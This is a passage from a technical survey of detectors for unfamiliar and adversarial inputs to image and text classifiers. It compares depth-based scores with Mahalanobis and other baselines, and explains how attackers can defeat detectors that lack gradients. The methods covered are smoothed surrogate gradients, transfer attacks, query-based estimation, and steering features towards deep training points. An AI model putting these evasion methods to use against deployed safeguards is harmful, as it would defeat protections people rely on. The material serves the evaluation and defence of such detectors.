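| Highest class probability | Classifier output | 89.7% | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last layer | 93.8% | 19.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Average of all layers | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Rank-weighted depth | Last layer | 92.6% | 37.8% |
| Rank-weighted depth | All layers joined | 96.1% | 19.1% |
| Rank-weighted depth (TRUSTED) | Average of all layers | 97.0% | 15.4% |

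TRUSTED's success depends on averaging the layers as well as on depth. On the last layer alone, depth rejects almost twice as many clean texts as the Mahalanobis distance. Averaging the layers more than halves the false positive rate of depth but doubles that of the Mahalanobis distance. Colombo and colleagues suspect that averaged features are too far from a normal distribution for the Mahalanobis distance to describe them well.

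The results again depend on the data. With SST2 as the training set, TRUSTED has a false positive rate of 30.7%, compared with 43.0% for the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. With TREC, the Mahalanobis distance does better, rejecting 4.4% of clean questions compared with 12.2% for TRUSTED.

For nearly all combinations of method and network, detection got worse as training continued, although the classifiers showed no sign of overfitting. On RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis distance overtook TRUSTED after 10,000 training steps. A developer who trains a classifier for longer may therefore need to choose the detector again.

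### Combining scores instead of features

TRUSTED combines the layers first and then computes one score. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) instead compute a score in each layer, which gives 12 scores per text for a 12-layer network. They then check whether this list looks like the lists for training texts.

They tested the idea on a broader benchmark, with classification tasks in four languages and up to 150 classes. The last layer was rarely the best one, and the best layer changed with the task. Some of their averages are:

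| Method | AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-weighted depth, last layer | 66% | 79% |
| Rank-weighted depth, averaged layers (as in TRUSTED) | 74% | 64% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 92% | 25% |
| Cosine similarity, last layer | 92% | 22% |
| Cosine similarity in every layer, combined by cosine similarity | 98% | 4% |
| Cosine similarity in every layer, combined by rank-weighted depth | 99% | 2% |

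Cosine similarity here measures the angle between a text's feature vector and that of the nearest training text. The best method therefore uses depth only in its second stage, to score 12 similarities. Using cosine similarity again in that stage works almost as well, so depth contributes little to the result. Depth also combined other scores poorly. When rank-weighted depth combined Mahalanobis distances from every layer, the AUROC was 81%, compared with 92% for the last layer alone.

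The fall of TRUSTED's method from 97% to 74% is surprising, particularly because several of the same researchers worked on both papers. One possible reason is that TRUSTED scores a text only against its predicted class, while Darrin and colleagues score it against every class and keep the most favourable result. With 150 classes, an unfamiliar text has 150 chances to score as normal. But the Mahalanobis distance still did well under the same rule, so this can't be the whole explanation.

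The best method's near-perfect score also calls for some caution, because the formula as printed compares each training text with a set that includes the text itself. That would make its similarity exactly 1 in every layer, so the lists for all training texts would be identical and useless for comparison. Each text was presumably left out of its own comparison in the experiments, but anyone reproducing the method should check.

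Darrin and colleagues do not expect the same gains on images. They cite earlier work in which the logits were best for detecting unfamiliar images and combining scores did not help.

### A depth that follows the shape of the data

Halfspace-mass depth has a single peak inside the data, so it suits compact classes better than curved or scattered ones. *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) uses a different depth to avoid this limitation.

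Their starting point is lens depth. Draw two data points at random and ask whether a new point x is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The lens depth of x is the chance that the answer is yes. In terms of a distance d, it is

LD(x) = P( max{ d(x, X₁), d(x, X₂) } ≤ d(X₁, X₂) )

where X₁ and X₂ are the two random data points. With ordinary straight-line distance, lens depth fails on data shaped like a crescent, because it gives high values to the empty space inside the curve.

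Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure distance along the data. The Fermat distance between two points is the smallest total over all routes that hop from one data point to another, where a hop of length r adds r^α to the total. They set α to 7 in their main experiments, so one hop of length 2 adds 2⁷ = 128, while two hops of length 1 add only 2. The route with the smallest total follows dense parts of the data and avoids gaps, so two points on opposite tips of a crescent are far apart even if the straight line between them is short.

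The usual version of this distance for samples replaces x by the nearest data point before measuring, so a point a million units away gets the same depth as the data point nearest to it. Nguyen and colleagues correct this by adding a term for the first hop from x to the data. Their depth then falls to zero far from the data, whereas halfspace-mass depth does not.

An image's lens-depth score is the highest depth of its features in any class. For a classifier trained on pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs, this score had an AUROC of 97.1%, compared with 94.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 99.4% for a method that trains two extra generative models. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, lens depth reached 93.6%. Distance to the nearest neighbours scored 92.6% on the same networks, and an ensemble of five separately trained networks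 scored 93.3%. The differences on CIFAR-10 are small, and the one between lens depth and the ensemble is about the size of the variation between training runs.

Lens depth is flexible, but it considers every pair of training points in a class, so its computation grows with the square of their number. Nguyen and colleagues reduced each feature vector to 25 numbers and summarised each class by at most 1,500 points, neither of which halfspace-mass depth requires.

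### Distance and depth scores since 2025

Recent comparisons of simple scores mostly leave out depth, so readers can only infer how it compares today from how its competitors perform. The Mahalanobis distance is still one of those competitors, partly because networks now produce better features.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used large pretrained networks without training them further. They fitted a single mean and covariance matrix to all the familiar data, ignoring class labels, and compared the resulting Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED. This more elaborate detector trains a small diffusion model on the features and uses it to judge how typical each input is of its surroundings. The table gives AUROCs for DINOv3, a family of vision networks, and for BERT and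 the language model Qwen3:

| Familiar data | Network | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 (photographs) | DINOv3, small | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet-200 (photographs) | DINOv3, large | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| SST (film reviews) | BERT | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| SST (film reviews) | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 95.1% | 94.9% |

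The choice between the two detectors changes the result by up to 16 points with weaker networks, where neither is always better, but by at most half a point with the strongest networks. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached between 98.3% and 99.7% with DINOv3, compared with 93.6% for lens depth on a much smaller network. Most of that difference probably comes from the networks. If detector choice also matters less for depth scores when the network is stronger, replacing the Mahalanobis distance with a depth score would matter less there than it did on BERT.

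A language model produces one vector per token, and many detectors average these into one vector for the whole text. Averaging can discard the differences a detector needs, even when the token vectors are good features. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. Ordinary texts have two tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average, whether a distance or a depth, can separate them.

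AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasise before it measures a distance. It was tested on a model that summarises BBC news, with four other sources of text as unfamiliar inputs. When the detectors accepted 95% of ordinary texts, the Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens also accepted 39.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and AP-OOD accepted 4.7%. The gap was widest for CNN news, the source most like the training data. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% of those articles, and AP-OOD accepted 13%.

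*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on images and found that none was best overall. For convolutional networks, scores based on the logits worked better when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features worked better when they were very different. For transformers, the best scores often measured how poorly a few main directions of variation could reconstruct the features.

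None of the 22 scores they compared is a depth, but their results for the Mahalanobis distance show how much the preparation of features matters. A version that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length was seldom among the best on small images, but on ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, compared with 6% for the ordinary version. Halfspace-mass depth also depends on how the network scales its features, so the same preparation might change its results considerably.

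### Unfamiliar inputs and inputs built to look familiar

Success on out-of-distribution inputs is weak evidence that a detector will catch adversarial examples. The inputs in these tests come from data sets collected for other purposes, and a detector does well if most of them happen to get suspicious scores. But an attacker needs only one input that gets a normal score and the wrong label, and can keep looking for it.

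If a detector rejects 99% of unfamiliar inputs, an attacker who submits 100 different versions, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who can see the score needs fewer attempts, because they can use it to decide which changes to keep. None of these experiments includes such an attacker.

Better features do not solve this problem by themselves. Barkley and colleagues found that larger DINOv3 networks placed unfamiliar images further from familiar ones, which made them easier to detect. But this finding is about ordinary photographs, and it implies no limit on how far an attacker can move an image's features by changing its pixels. A network that separates different inputs more sharply may also respond more strongly to small changes.

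Scoring several layers might make an attack harder if the input had to look ordinary in all of them, but TRUSTED requires only their average to look ordinary. An unusual shift in one layer can cancel an opposite shift in another, as with the tokens in Hofmann and colleagues' example. An ordinary text from another data set would do this only by chance, but an attacker who knows that the detector averages the layers could search for an input whose shifts cancel.

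## Why a missing gradient need not stop an attacker

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an input that it accepts, usually by following the detector's gradient. Proponents of halfspace-mass depth argue that their score gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

### What the papers claim

Picot and colleagues claim only that the missing gradient makes HAMPER "harder" to attack with gradient-based methods.

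Colombo and colleagues write in their introduction that LAROUSSE's lack of a gradient provides "security guarantees" against attackers who might rely on gradients. They call the detector "robust to gradient-based attacks" in their list of contributions, and in an appendix they credit it with "an extra layer of security" that the Mahalanobis distance and GPT-2 lack.

Saying that a detector is harder to attack is a weaker claim than guaranteeing that it resists attack. A harder attack can need some extra programming or computation and still succeed every time. A guarantee would have to specify which attacks fail, and up to what size of change to the input. Colombo and colleagues don't prove a theorem of this kind, and they didn't attack their own detector.

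The argument that a missing gradient protects a detector is older than these detectors. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) attributes the weakness of earlier detectors to their differentiability and presents one that takes discrete sets of points as input. The attack on it used no gradient and moved each example's features towards the nearest clean sample with a different label. Only 16% of the examples got past the new detector, compared with 72% and 80% for two differentiable ones. But the paper describes the attack on all three as the same. If so, the attack always took its direction from a clean sample and never from a gradient, so the missing gradient can't explain the difference.

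### Why a standard attack gets no direction

The claim relies on the detector's score changing only when the feature vector crosses a cut. A tiny movement almost never crosses one, so the gradient is zero except exactly on a cut, where the score jumps and has no gradient.

When an adaptive attack adds the Mahalanobis distance to its loss, the distance contributes to the gradient. The computed halfspace-mass depth adds zero to the gradient however heavily the attacker weights it, so the attack takes the same steps as one that ignores the detector. The claim is therefore correct for an attacker who only runs standard PGD on the detector's code.

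Evaluators may also wrongly conclude that the detector is robust because their adaptive attack does no better than a fixed one. Researchers use the term "gradient masking" for apparent robustness that arises only because gradients are missing or misleading.

Whether a missing gradient protects a system depends on whether the system's outputs still show an attacker which way to move. A password check has no gradient and gives the same answer to every wrong guess, so an attacker can't tell whether a guess was close. The depth changes in steps, like a staircase. It is flat within each step, but an attacker can find which direction raises it by comparing its values at points a few steps apart.

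### The slope behind the steps

For data on a line with a smooth density f, Chen and colleagues write the depth as a double integral of f, which makes it twice differentiable. Its slope, as in their concavity proof, is (1 − 2F(x)) / (r₂ − r₁), where F(x) is the share of the data below x. Its second derivative is −2f(x) / (r₂ − r₁). The depth therefore has a gradient, even though the detector's estimate of it does not.

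The steps come from using a finite number of cut points. Suppose the data are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the algorithm has drawn the cut points −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The table compares the resulting score with the exact depth, which averages over all cut points from −2 to 2:

| Position | Score from four cuts | Its slope | Exact depth | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.690 | −0.05 |
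| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.665 | −0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.620 | −0.15 |
| 1.7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.545 | −0.15 |

The score from four cuts drops by 0.05 at 0.5 and by 0.15 at 1.5, and is flat in between. The exact depth falls by the same amounts, but gradually. With 400 evenly spaced cuts, the steps would be 0.01 apart and at most 0.0015 high.

The small number of data points makes the slope of the exact depth change suddenly at each point, but the depth itself never jumps, so the small number of points does not cause the steps.

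In d dimensions, the depth is an average of one-dimensional depths over all directions u, so its gradient is an average as well:

∇HM(x) = average over directions u of u × (1 − 2Fᵤ(u · x)) / wᵤ

Here Fᵤ(u · x) is the share of the data that project below x, and wᵤ is the width of the range of cut points along u. The formula follows from Chen and colleagues' one-dimensional slope and their averaging over directions, though they don't write it out. If 80% of the data project below x along a direction, it contributes a vector of length 0.6/wᵤ pointing towards the data. A direction contributes nothing if x projects beyond its cut points.

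With 10,000 halfspaces, the score changes in very small steps. In the earlier example of 768 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, moving one feature by 3 crossed about 290 cuts. The score therefore changes about once for every 0.01 of movement, by at most 0.0001 at each cut.

An attacker can also estimate the exact gradient by averaging the formula over random directions. Under the same assumptions, 10,000 directions give an estimate about 30 degrees from the exact gradient, and moving along it achieves about 86% of the best possible initial progress. With 100,000 directions, the angle shrinks to about 11 degrees. Real features are correlated and less regular, so these figures are only a rough guide.

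### Moving towards the centre

Chen and colleagues proved that halfspace-mass depth is concave inside the region, so a search for greater depth there can't get stuck at a local maximum in feature space that is lower than the global one. They do not discuss attackers themselves.

Because the depth is concave, an attacker does not even need its slope. The attacker can pick a training example of the wrong class that has a high depth and move the feature vector straight towards it. Moving halfway raises the depth by at least half the difference in depth between the two points.

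An attacker can therefore replace the depth in the loss with the squared distance to a deep training example. This distance has a gradient everywhere, and the attacker can compute it without knowing the halfspaces. The attack in *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* used much the same idea, but without concavity to justify it.

With LAROUSSE's λ of 0.5, concavity holds only within the range of the cut points, and many inputs project outside it.

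A weaker property holds for every λ. On a line, moving towards the median never lowers the exact depth, because the slope is never negative below the median, never positive above it, and zero beyond the cut points. If the features of a class are symmetric about a centre, that centre projects onto the median in every direction, so moving straight towards it never lowers the depth from any starting point. Real classes are at best roughly symmetric, so this is probably a good direction for an attack, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

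### Attacks that need no true gradient

Attackers have three general ways to replace a missing gradient. They can use a smooth stand-in for the score, transfer an attack from another model, or estimate the gradient from queries.

A smooth stand-in replaces each jump with a gradual rise. For a cut at s, the attacker can use the sigmoid curve

1 / (1 + e^(−(u · x − s)/τ))

which goes from 0 to 1 as x crosses the cut. A larger τ spreads the rise over a longer distance. The gradient of the smoothed score is called a surrogate gradient. The attacker uses it only to choose a direction, and checks each move against the real score.

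In the example with four cuts and τ = 0.5, the smoothed score has a slope of −0.055 at position 0.7, close to the exact −0.05. With τ = 0.01, the slope there is practically zero again, so the attacker has to choose a suitable width.

Statisticians already smooth depths in this way for other purposes. Ramsay, Jagannath and Chenouri (2022), in *Differentially private multivariate medians*, wanted to find the deepest point of a data set, but gradient descent does not work on a score made of steps. They studied a related depth that also averages over random directions, and replaced its steps with sigmoids. Their program found the deepest of all possible points for 10,000 data points in 100 dimensions in less than a second on a personal computer. Once the sigmoid was sharp enough, its exact shape made little difference. An attacker faces a similar task in feature space, but must also find an input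 that produces the desired features.

Smoothing also works for depths defined by a minimum. In *Fast kernel half-space depth for data with non-convex supports*, Castellanos, Mozharovskyi and colleagues (2023) replaced halfspaces with balls that touch the point x and looked for the ball with the smallest share of the data. They replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a data point lies in the ball with a sigmoid, so they could search by gradient descent. As the smoothing shrinks, the smoothed depth approaches the original. More recently, Castellanos and Mozharovskyi obtained smoother variants of Tukey depth by changing how they penalise the classifier that tries to separate x from the data. Tukey depth corresponds to counting the classifier's errors, which they replaced with the losses of logistic regression and support vector machines. Both papers use the gradient to compute the depth rather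 than to move x.

An attacker who uses a smooth stand-in needs either the detector's halfspaces or enough similar data to draw new ones, as well as access to the network's gradients. Computing the score and its surrogate gradient adds only about 15 million multiplications for 10,000 halfspaces and 768 features, about 0.2% of the number in one pass of a 100-token text through BERT.

In a transfer attack, the attacker targets a substitute model or score and hopes that the result also works against the real one. The Mahalanobis distance is an obvious substitute for the depth. If the features of a class were spread equally in all directions, the two would rank all points in the same order. The more stretched or lopsided the features are, the more the rankings can differ.

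The classifier's own gradient may also help. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how adversarial changes move an input's representation away from the prototype of its true class and towards that of the wrong class. An attack that continues after the label flips may therefore increase the input's depth in the wrong class without using the detector. Testing with attacks that stop at the flip, as text attacks usually do, would make a depth detector look stronger than it is. Transfer attacks require the least knowledge of the defence, but they are less reliable and may require larger changes to the input.

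The last option is to estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing their scores. The inputs must be far enough apart that some cuts fall between them. In the example with four cuts, inputs at 0.6 and 0.8 both score 0.65, so the attacker learns nothing from comparing them. Inputs at −0.3 and 1.7 score 0.70 and 0.50, which shows that the depth falls to the right.

An attacker who doesn't know how the system works can use many queries to estimate how changes to the input affect its score. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so testing an increase and a decrease in each takes 6,144 queries for a single step of the attack. Changing many pixels at once in random patterns takes fewer queries but gives less precise estimates. The attack is harder still if the system reveals only whether it accepted the input, not the score.

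### What still stands in the attacker's way

The network between the input and the features is a more serious obstacle than the steps in the depth function. The depth is not concave in pixels or words, so a search can get stuck. A small change to the input also may not produce any feature vector that the detector accepts.

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) tested a different kind of detector with an attack that handles these two problems in turn. The attack first queried the detector alone, up to 10,000 times, to find features it would accept. It then searched for an input that would produce those features. Only 14% of the attacked inputs that the detector had caught became undetected, so reaching a given set of features was evidently difficult, though a better search might succeed more often.

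The network protects every score that uses its features, including those with gradients, but this protection was not enough to stop Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attack on the simplified Mahalanobis detector. LAROUSSE may even make the attacker's task easier in one respect, because it measures depth in the predicted class. Moving an input deeper into the wrong class then makes the wrong label more secure and also raises the depth, both of which the attacker wants.

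A defender can also require an input to look normal in several layers at once. The attacker then has to add a loss term for each layer, and the terms may conflict. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a simultaneous attack on two layers that evaded every tested detector that models features by a mean and covariance. However, those examples were heavily altered images whose label had to stay the same, which leaves an attacker more freedom than having to flip the label with a small change.

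HAMPER may benefit more from several layers because its output depends on the combination of depths, and greater depth is not always better. Concavity is less useful to the attacker here because a classifier trained on many concave depths does not necessarily have a concave output.

A defender could also keep the random directions secret or redraw them for every input. Carlini and colleagues' guidelines permit a small secret of this kind, but it adds little protection here. With 10,000 halfspaces, the computed score typically differs from the exact depth by at most 0.005, so attackers can closely predict the defender's score using their own random directions. They should change these directions during the attack to avoid overfitting to one set. Using fewer directions would make the defender's score harder to predict, but also less accurate on clean inputs.

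Ramsay and colleagues prove a related result for their smoothed depth. With enough random directions, the computed depth is close to the average over all directions at every point simultaneously. The number of directions required grows with the dimension times the number of data points, and would probably be in the billions for a detector with 768 features. But an attack needs far fewer, because the scores have to agree only at the input the attacker finally submits.

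Redrawing 10,000 halfspaces for each input would take about 250 million multiplications, or 3% of a pass through BERT. It would make an attacker's estimates from queries noisier, but it would also give an input near the threshold a different score each time, so the attacker could resubmit it until it passed.

Limiting queries hinders attackers who depend on them. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a monitor that detects such attackers by the similar inputs they tend to send. Within three queries on average, it detected six attacks designed to evade monitoring, and none of them succeeded. Against two earlier monitors, the same attacks succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time. But no such monitor can detect the attempts of someone who has a copy of the network and the detector and tests inputs privately.

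Finally, text is discrete, so there may be no acceptable wording that passes the detector. This protects text detectors with gradients as well.

For the same reason, a missing gradient matters less for text. The attacks in STAKEOUT already search without gradients. An attacker who knows LAROUSSE could compute the depth at each attempt, with little extra computation, and choose replacements that flip the label and raise the depth.

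## Informed attackers against defences without usable gradients

Researchers have attacked many other defences whose gradients are missing or misleading, using full knowledge of how each defence worked. None of these defences computes a depth, so the results apply to halfspace-mass depth only by analogy, and each result's relevance depends on how closely the defence resembles a depth score.

### Nine defences from one conference

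In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attackers, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

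| Method | Data | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Missing | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Missing and random | 0% |
| LID | CIFAR-10 | Missing or wrong | 5% |
| Randomly switching off units | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
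| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

The data sets and the permitted changes differ, so the percentages do not rank the methods.

Of the seven defences, thermometer encoding is the most similar to a depth score. It replaces each colour value with a row of digits, each of which is 1 if the value exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit is in effect a halfspace test along the axis of a single pixel, whereas halfspace-mass depth uses random directions in feature space. Like the computed depth, the encoding has zero gradient almost everywhere.

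The method's inventors had designed their own attack for these digits, which reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50% at an ε of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues computed the network's output with the real digits but replaced each step with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 1% at an ε of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. When the inventors added adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

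Using the ramp for the output as well made the attack many times less effective, probably because the network had been trained only on exact digits, not intermediate values. This should be less of a problem when attacking a depth detector, because the steps in a depth score come after the network, so the features stay exact and the network's own gradient stays intact.

The input transformations are a looser analogy. They include compressing the image as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels, and "quilting", which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests. For transformations without a gradient, Athalye and colleagues treated the output as equal to the input when computing the gradient, since the two images look much alike. For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell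 to zero, and every attack produced the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

The same shortcut does not work for a depth, which is a single number and not a copy of the input, so the attacker needs a sigmoid or something similar. The averaging does work against a detector that redraws its halfspaces for each input. Knowing how the system made its random draws was enough to defeat the transformations, although the paper that introduced them had called the attacker's ignorance of the draws "particularly crucial".

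### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest that an attack failed because of masking:

- Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
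- Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

The third sign, that unlimited attacks sometimes fail, is easy to check for a depth detector. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the whole image with a clean image of another class, which the detector accepts as often as any other clean image. If unlimited attacks succeed less often than that, the attack is flawed. The second sign, that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, is likely to appear because a black-box attack can use the computed depth to estimate a search direction and ordinary PGD cannot.

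The absence of all five signs is only weak evidence that a defence does not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they studied defences that add random noise inside the network and found that the signs do not cover every case of masking.

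### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose, whereas most masking in 2018 was a side effect of a defence's design. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, and the network's prediction then changes abruptly.

Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained network and 13.1% for an ordinary one, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested it and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and circumvented all thirteen.

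They began with ordinary PGD, but the loss fluctuated without steady progress. They then plotted the network's output along a random direction. Within 0.1% of the pixel range, it stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again. A gradient describes only the flat stretch on which it is computed, so at each of 100 steps they estimated the slope over a wider area from 20,000 random changes to the image. Accuracy fell to zero for the ordinary network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, which is lower than adversarial training alone would have given.

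The plateaus and jumps in k-winners-take-all resemble those of the depth score, but the depth should be easier to smooth because its jumps are tiny. The jumps in k-winners-take-all occur inside the network, where every later layer can magnify them. Attacking it also takes millions of evaluations per image, whereas the slope of the depth can be calculated from a formula. The depth detector is harder to attack in one respect, because the attacker has to evade the detector as well as change the label.

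Tramèr and colleagues also describe a hypothetical defence that is more like depth than any of the real ones. It rounds the final outputs of an undefended network to very fine steps. Every gradient is then zero or undefined, but an attacker can still find the slope by comparing outputs at two points a little further apart. An attacker with a copy of the network could also remove the rounding. A computed depth has the same stepped structure, although its steps come from random sampling.

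The inventors of k-winners-take-all tested it with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues disagree. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if their training started from different random values, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. If a depth detector withstood transfer attacks, that would therefore be weak evidence of robustness, particularly if the attacker's substitute network matched the target poorly.

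### Nearest-neighbour votes

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to an input and chooses the most common label among them. Like halfspace-mass depth, it counts training examples on one side of a boundary, and the count changes only in steps. Its boundary is a sphere around the input, while halfspace-mass depth uses flat cuts.

Deep k-nearest neighbours applies this rule to the features in every layer of a network and adds up the votes. It also computes a credibility score, which is low when the labels of an input's neighbours agree less than they do for held-out clean examples. Of the defences discussed here, it is the most similar to a layer-by-layer depth detector because it counts training examples in several layers.

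The inventors of the deep k-nearest neighbours defence tested it with an adaptive attack that moved an image's first-layer features towards those of one image from another class. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, repeated this attack on MNIST with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, and the defence still classified 88.9% of digits correctly. In the defence, a training example votes only if it lies within a certain distance of the input. For a stronger attack, they replaced this abrupt cutoff with a smooth sigmoid and summed the result over all layers. Accuracy fell to 17.4%, and to zero when they allowed changes of up to 0.3.

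An attack that uses a smooth stand-in is approximate, but it can come close to the best possible attack. For a classifier that uses one neighbour and compares raw pixels, an exact method can find the smallest change that works. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, compared this method with an improved version of their stand-in attack, using images of threes and fives. The exact method took 30 hours and found changes with an average length of 2.48. The stand-in attack took five minutes and found changes averaging 2.75, about 11% longer.

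The improved attack updates its choice of training examples as the image moves, and it also starts from nearby images of other classes so that it is less likely to get stuck. It fooled three defences that apply nearest neighbours to a network's features on all 100 test digits. These are the average lengths of the changes it needed for two of them, with results for the networks alone from a standard attack:

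| Classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Nearest neighbours in one layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |

Neighbour votes made an ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, but adversarial training helped much more. Adding the votes to an adversarially trained network made it easier to fool.

*AdvKnn* (2019) replaces the neighbour search with a small differentiable network, which lets existing gradient attacks run against the same defences. Attackers can evidently use more than one kind of substitute for the search.

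### Two defences that kept some robustness

The credibility score of deep k-nearest neighbours, which can serve as a detector, was harder to fool than the votes. In their 2020 paper, Sitawarin and Wagner changed the attack to keep an altered digit only if about 98% or more of its neighbours belonged to the wrong class. The average change grew from 1.75 to 3.39, more than is needed to fool an adversarially trained network without a detector. Changes this large were clearly visible, and the altered digits began to take on features of the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good filter on MNIST, but warn that a better attack could overturn this.

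The filter also rejects many clean digits. In Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier experiments, a credibility threshold of 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, and 28% of the attacked digits still passed. The digits in the later experiment had a credibility of at least 0.275, so a detector would need a threshold above that to stop them, which would reject even more clean digits. MNIST is also unusually favourable to defenders, since earlier research found other image sets easier to attack.

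The missing gradient cannot explain this success, because the attack had a working substitute for it. A more likely reason is that the altered digit had to have the right neighbours in four layers at once. A depth detector that scores several layers might benefit in the same way, but LAROUSSE would not, because it scores only the last layer.

ME-Net also kept part of its robustness under attack. It discards random pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest, and trains the network on the reconstructions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using a smooth approximation of the reconstruction and averaging over the random choices, and the network still classified 15% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then removed the reconstruction step, which gave them an exact gradient, but the attack did no better. The remaining robustness therefore came from what the network had learned in training, not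 from the reconstruction step's lack of a gradient.

### Testing the attack before trusting the defence

When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to tell these apart. They plant a weakness in the defence and check whether the attack finds it:

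1. Take a clean image and draw random altered versions, some well within the permitted limit ε and others exactly at the limit.
2. Compute the features of all these versions with the original network.
3. Train a new final layer that gives the two groups different labels. Every version at the limit is now an adversarial example for the clean image.
4. Run the original attack on this altered network.

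The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. It should also do much better than random guessing with a similar number of attempts, since otherwise the planted weakness was too easy to find.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed a test of whether their attacks could find a planted weakness. One of these defences had a reported accuracy of about 60% under attack, but the original attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to the attack's small number of steps and to a programming error that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. With both corrected, the attack passed the test and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 1% or less.

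Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed. One of them used a sound attack but gave it the wrong labels, an error the test cannot detect.

For a detector, the test must be run in two versions. In the regular version, the attack must find planted examples that the detector accepts. But the detector may reject almost nothing in this artificial task, so an attack could pass while ignoring the detector. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find planted examples that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

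Applying this test to LAROUSSE would take some adaptation. LAROUSSE measures depth within the predicted class, and the test's two new labels have no training examples, so an evaluator could let it keep using the class that the original network predicts. For text, a list of permitted word changes would have to replace ε. In the inverted test, the attack has to lower the depth below the threshold. PGD run directly on the detector's code would probably fail, but an attack with a good surrogate gradient should pass. If such an attack still failed against the real detector, that would be much better evidence for depth than anything published about LAROUSSE.

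### Attacks that only send queries

Black-box attacks do not need gradients, so they apply directly to a depth detector. Score-based attacks use the system's numerical outputs to estimate which input changes help. Defenders can perturb those outputs, but Fu, Luo and Guo (2026) show in *Dashed Line Defense* that adaptive attackers can bypass even the leading defence of this kind that works without access to the model's weights, and they propose a replacement.

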